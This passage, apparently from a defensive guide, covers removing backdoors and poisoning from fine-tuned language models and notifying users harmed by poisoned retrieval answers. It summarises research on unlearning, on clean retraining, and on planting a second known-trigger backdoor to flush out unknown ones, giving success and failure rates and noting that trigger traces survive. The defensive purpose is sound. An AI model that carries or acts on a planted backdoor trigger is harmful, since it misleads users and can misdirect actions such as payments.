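Unlearning tries to avoid retraining by changing the existing weights. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a 2026 survey, defines its aim as

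$$U(D,D_f,A(D))\approx A(D\setminus D_f).$$

Here $D$ is the training data, $D_f$ is the part to forget, $A$ is the training method and $U$ is the unlearning method. The repaired model should behave like one trained without $D_f$. According to the survey, methods that guarantee this are infeasible for large language models, mainly because they require too much computation. But a company that only fine-tunes can meet the standard for its own data by fine-tuning the base model again without $D_f$, which takes about as much computation as the original fine-tuning run.

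Approximate unlearning has a poor record against poisoning. *Position* (2026), a paper on the misuse of the term "unlearning", cites tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which the methods often failed to remove the poisoned behaviour, even when the researchers supplied exactly the poisoned examples. *SoK* (2025), a survey, describes models that recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge after harmless further training. If the same happens with backdoors, later fine-tuning could restore one that the company thought it had removed.

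Further training on clean data has had mixed results in removing backdoors. Souly and colleagues nearly eliminated one this way. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B, then trained it on about 84 million tokens of ordinary web text, but the backdoors worked as well as before. The clean training was less than half as long as the training that had planted them, so more might have helped. Still, a company can't assume that its routine updates will remove a backdoor.

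Bouger and colleagues had more success when they knew a trigger. They trained the model on text that contained the trigger followed by a normal continuation, which removed that backdoor and sometimes others too. Removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French, but backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of others.

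This suggests that a defender could remove an unknown backdoor by planting a second one with a known trigger, then removing that one in the hope that the first disappears too. *BackFlush* (2026) reports that a version of this method eliminates existing backdoors. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) found in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* that the method usually works but sometimes fails. In their 115 experiments on agents built on the small open model Qwen3-8B, planting the second backdoor was enough to erase about 56% of the original ones. In some other cases, the attacker's trigger survived but set off the second backdoor's action.

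The researchers then trained the second backdoor away in 40 runs, and the original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 35 of them. Even when the model behaved normally again, they found traces of the old trigger in its internal activations. The first step alone also worked less well on backdoors planted in groups of two to four, removing only 36% of them.

A one-in-eight chance of failure is too high for an agent that can transfer money, especially because a company that doesn't know the original trigger can't easily tell whether the repair worked. The method makes more sense for a downloaded model with no clean version to return to. When a verified checkpoint exists, retraining from it is better.

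### Notifying people who relied on the answers

Restoring the data doesn't correct a payment already sent to the wrong account. If the log records the hash of each chunk behind every answer, the team can search for the altered chunk's hash and list the people who received an affected answer. The list should also include other software that used those answers and anyone who received a report based on them.

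Some answers on the list will be right, because a model can retrieve a passage without using it. The team can run each logged prompt again with the correct passage in place of the false one, several times if the model's wording varies. If the account number in the answer changes, the team should call that user the same day. The team shouldn't wait for all the results before warning people who may be about to make a payment.

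A useful notice includes the original question and its date, the false statement, the correct one, and the action the user should check. For an accounts clerk, it would include a warning that the account number given on 12 August was false, with instructions to stop any pending payment and call the bank about completed ones. A general warning that "some answers may have been inaccurate" would not tell the clerk what to do.

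If the company keeps logs for only 90 days, the logs it has on 1 October go back no further than 3 July. The team can't identify who received false answers during the first 32 days, so it has to warn everyone who could have asked about the supplier in that time and check the payment records directly.

The company may also be legally required to report the damage. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, unauthorised alteration of personal data counts as a breach, even if nobody outside the company read it. The company normally has to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning about the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. It will probably have to send that notice before it finishes tracing the damage, and add the details later.
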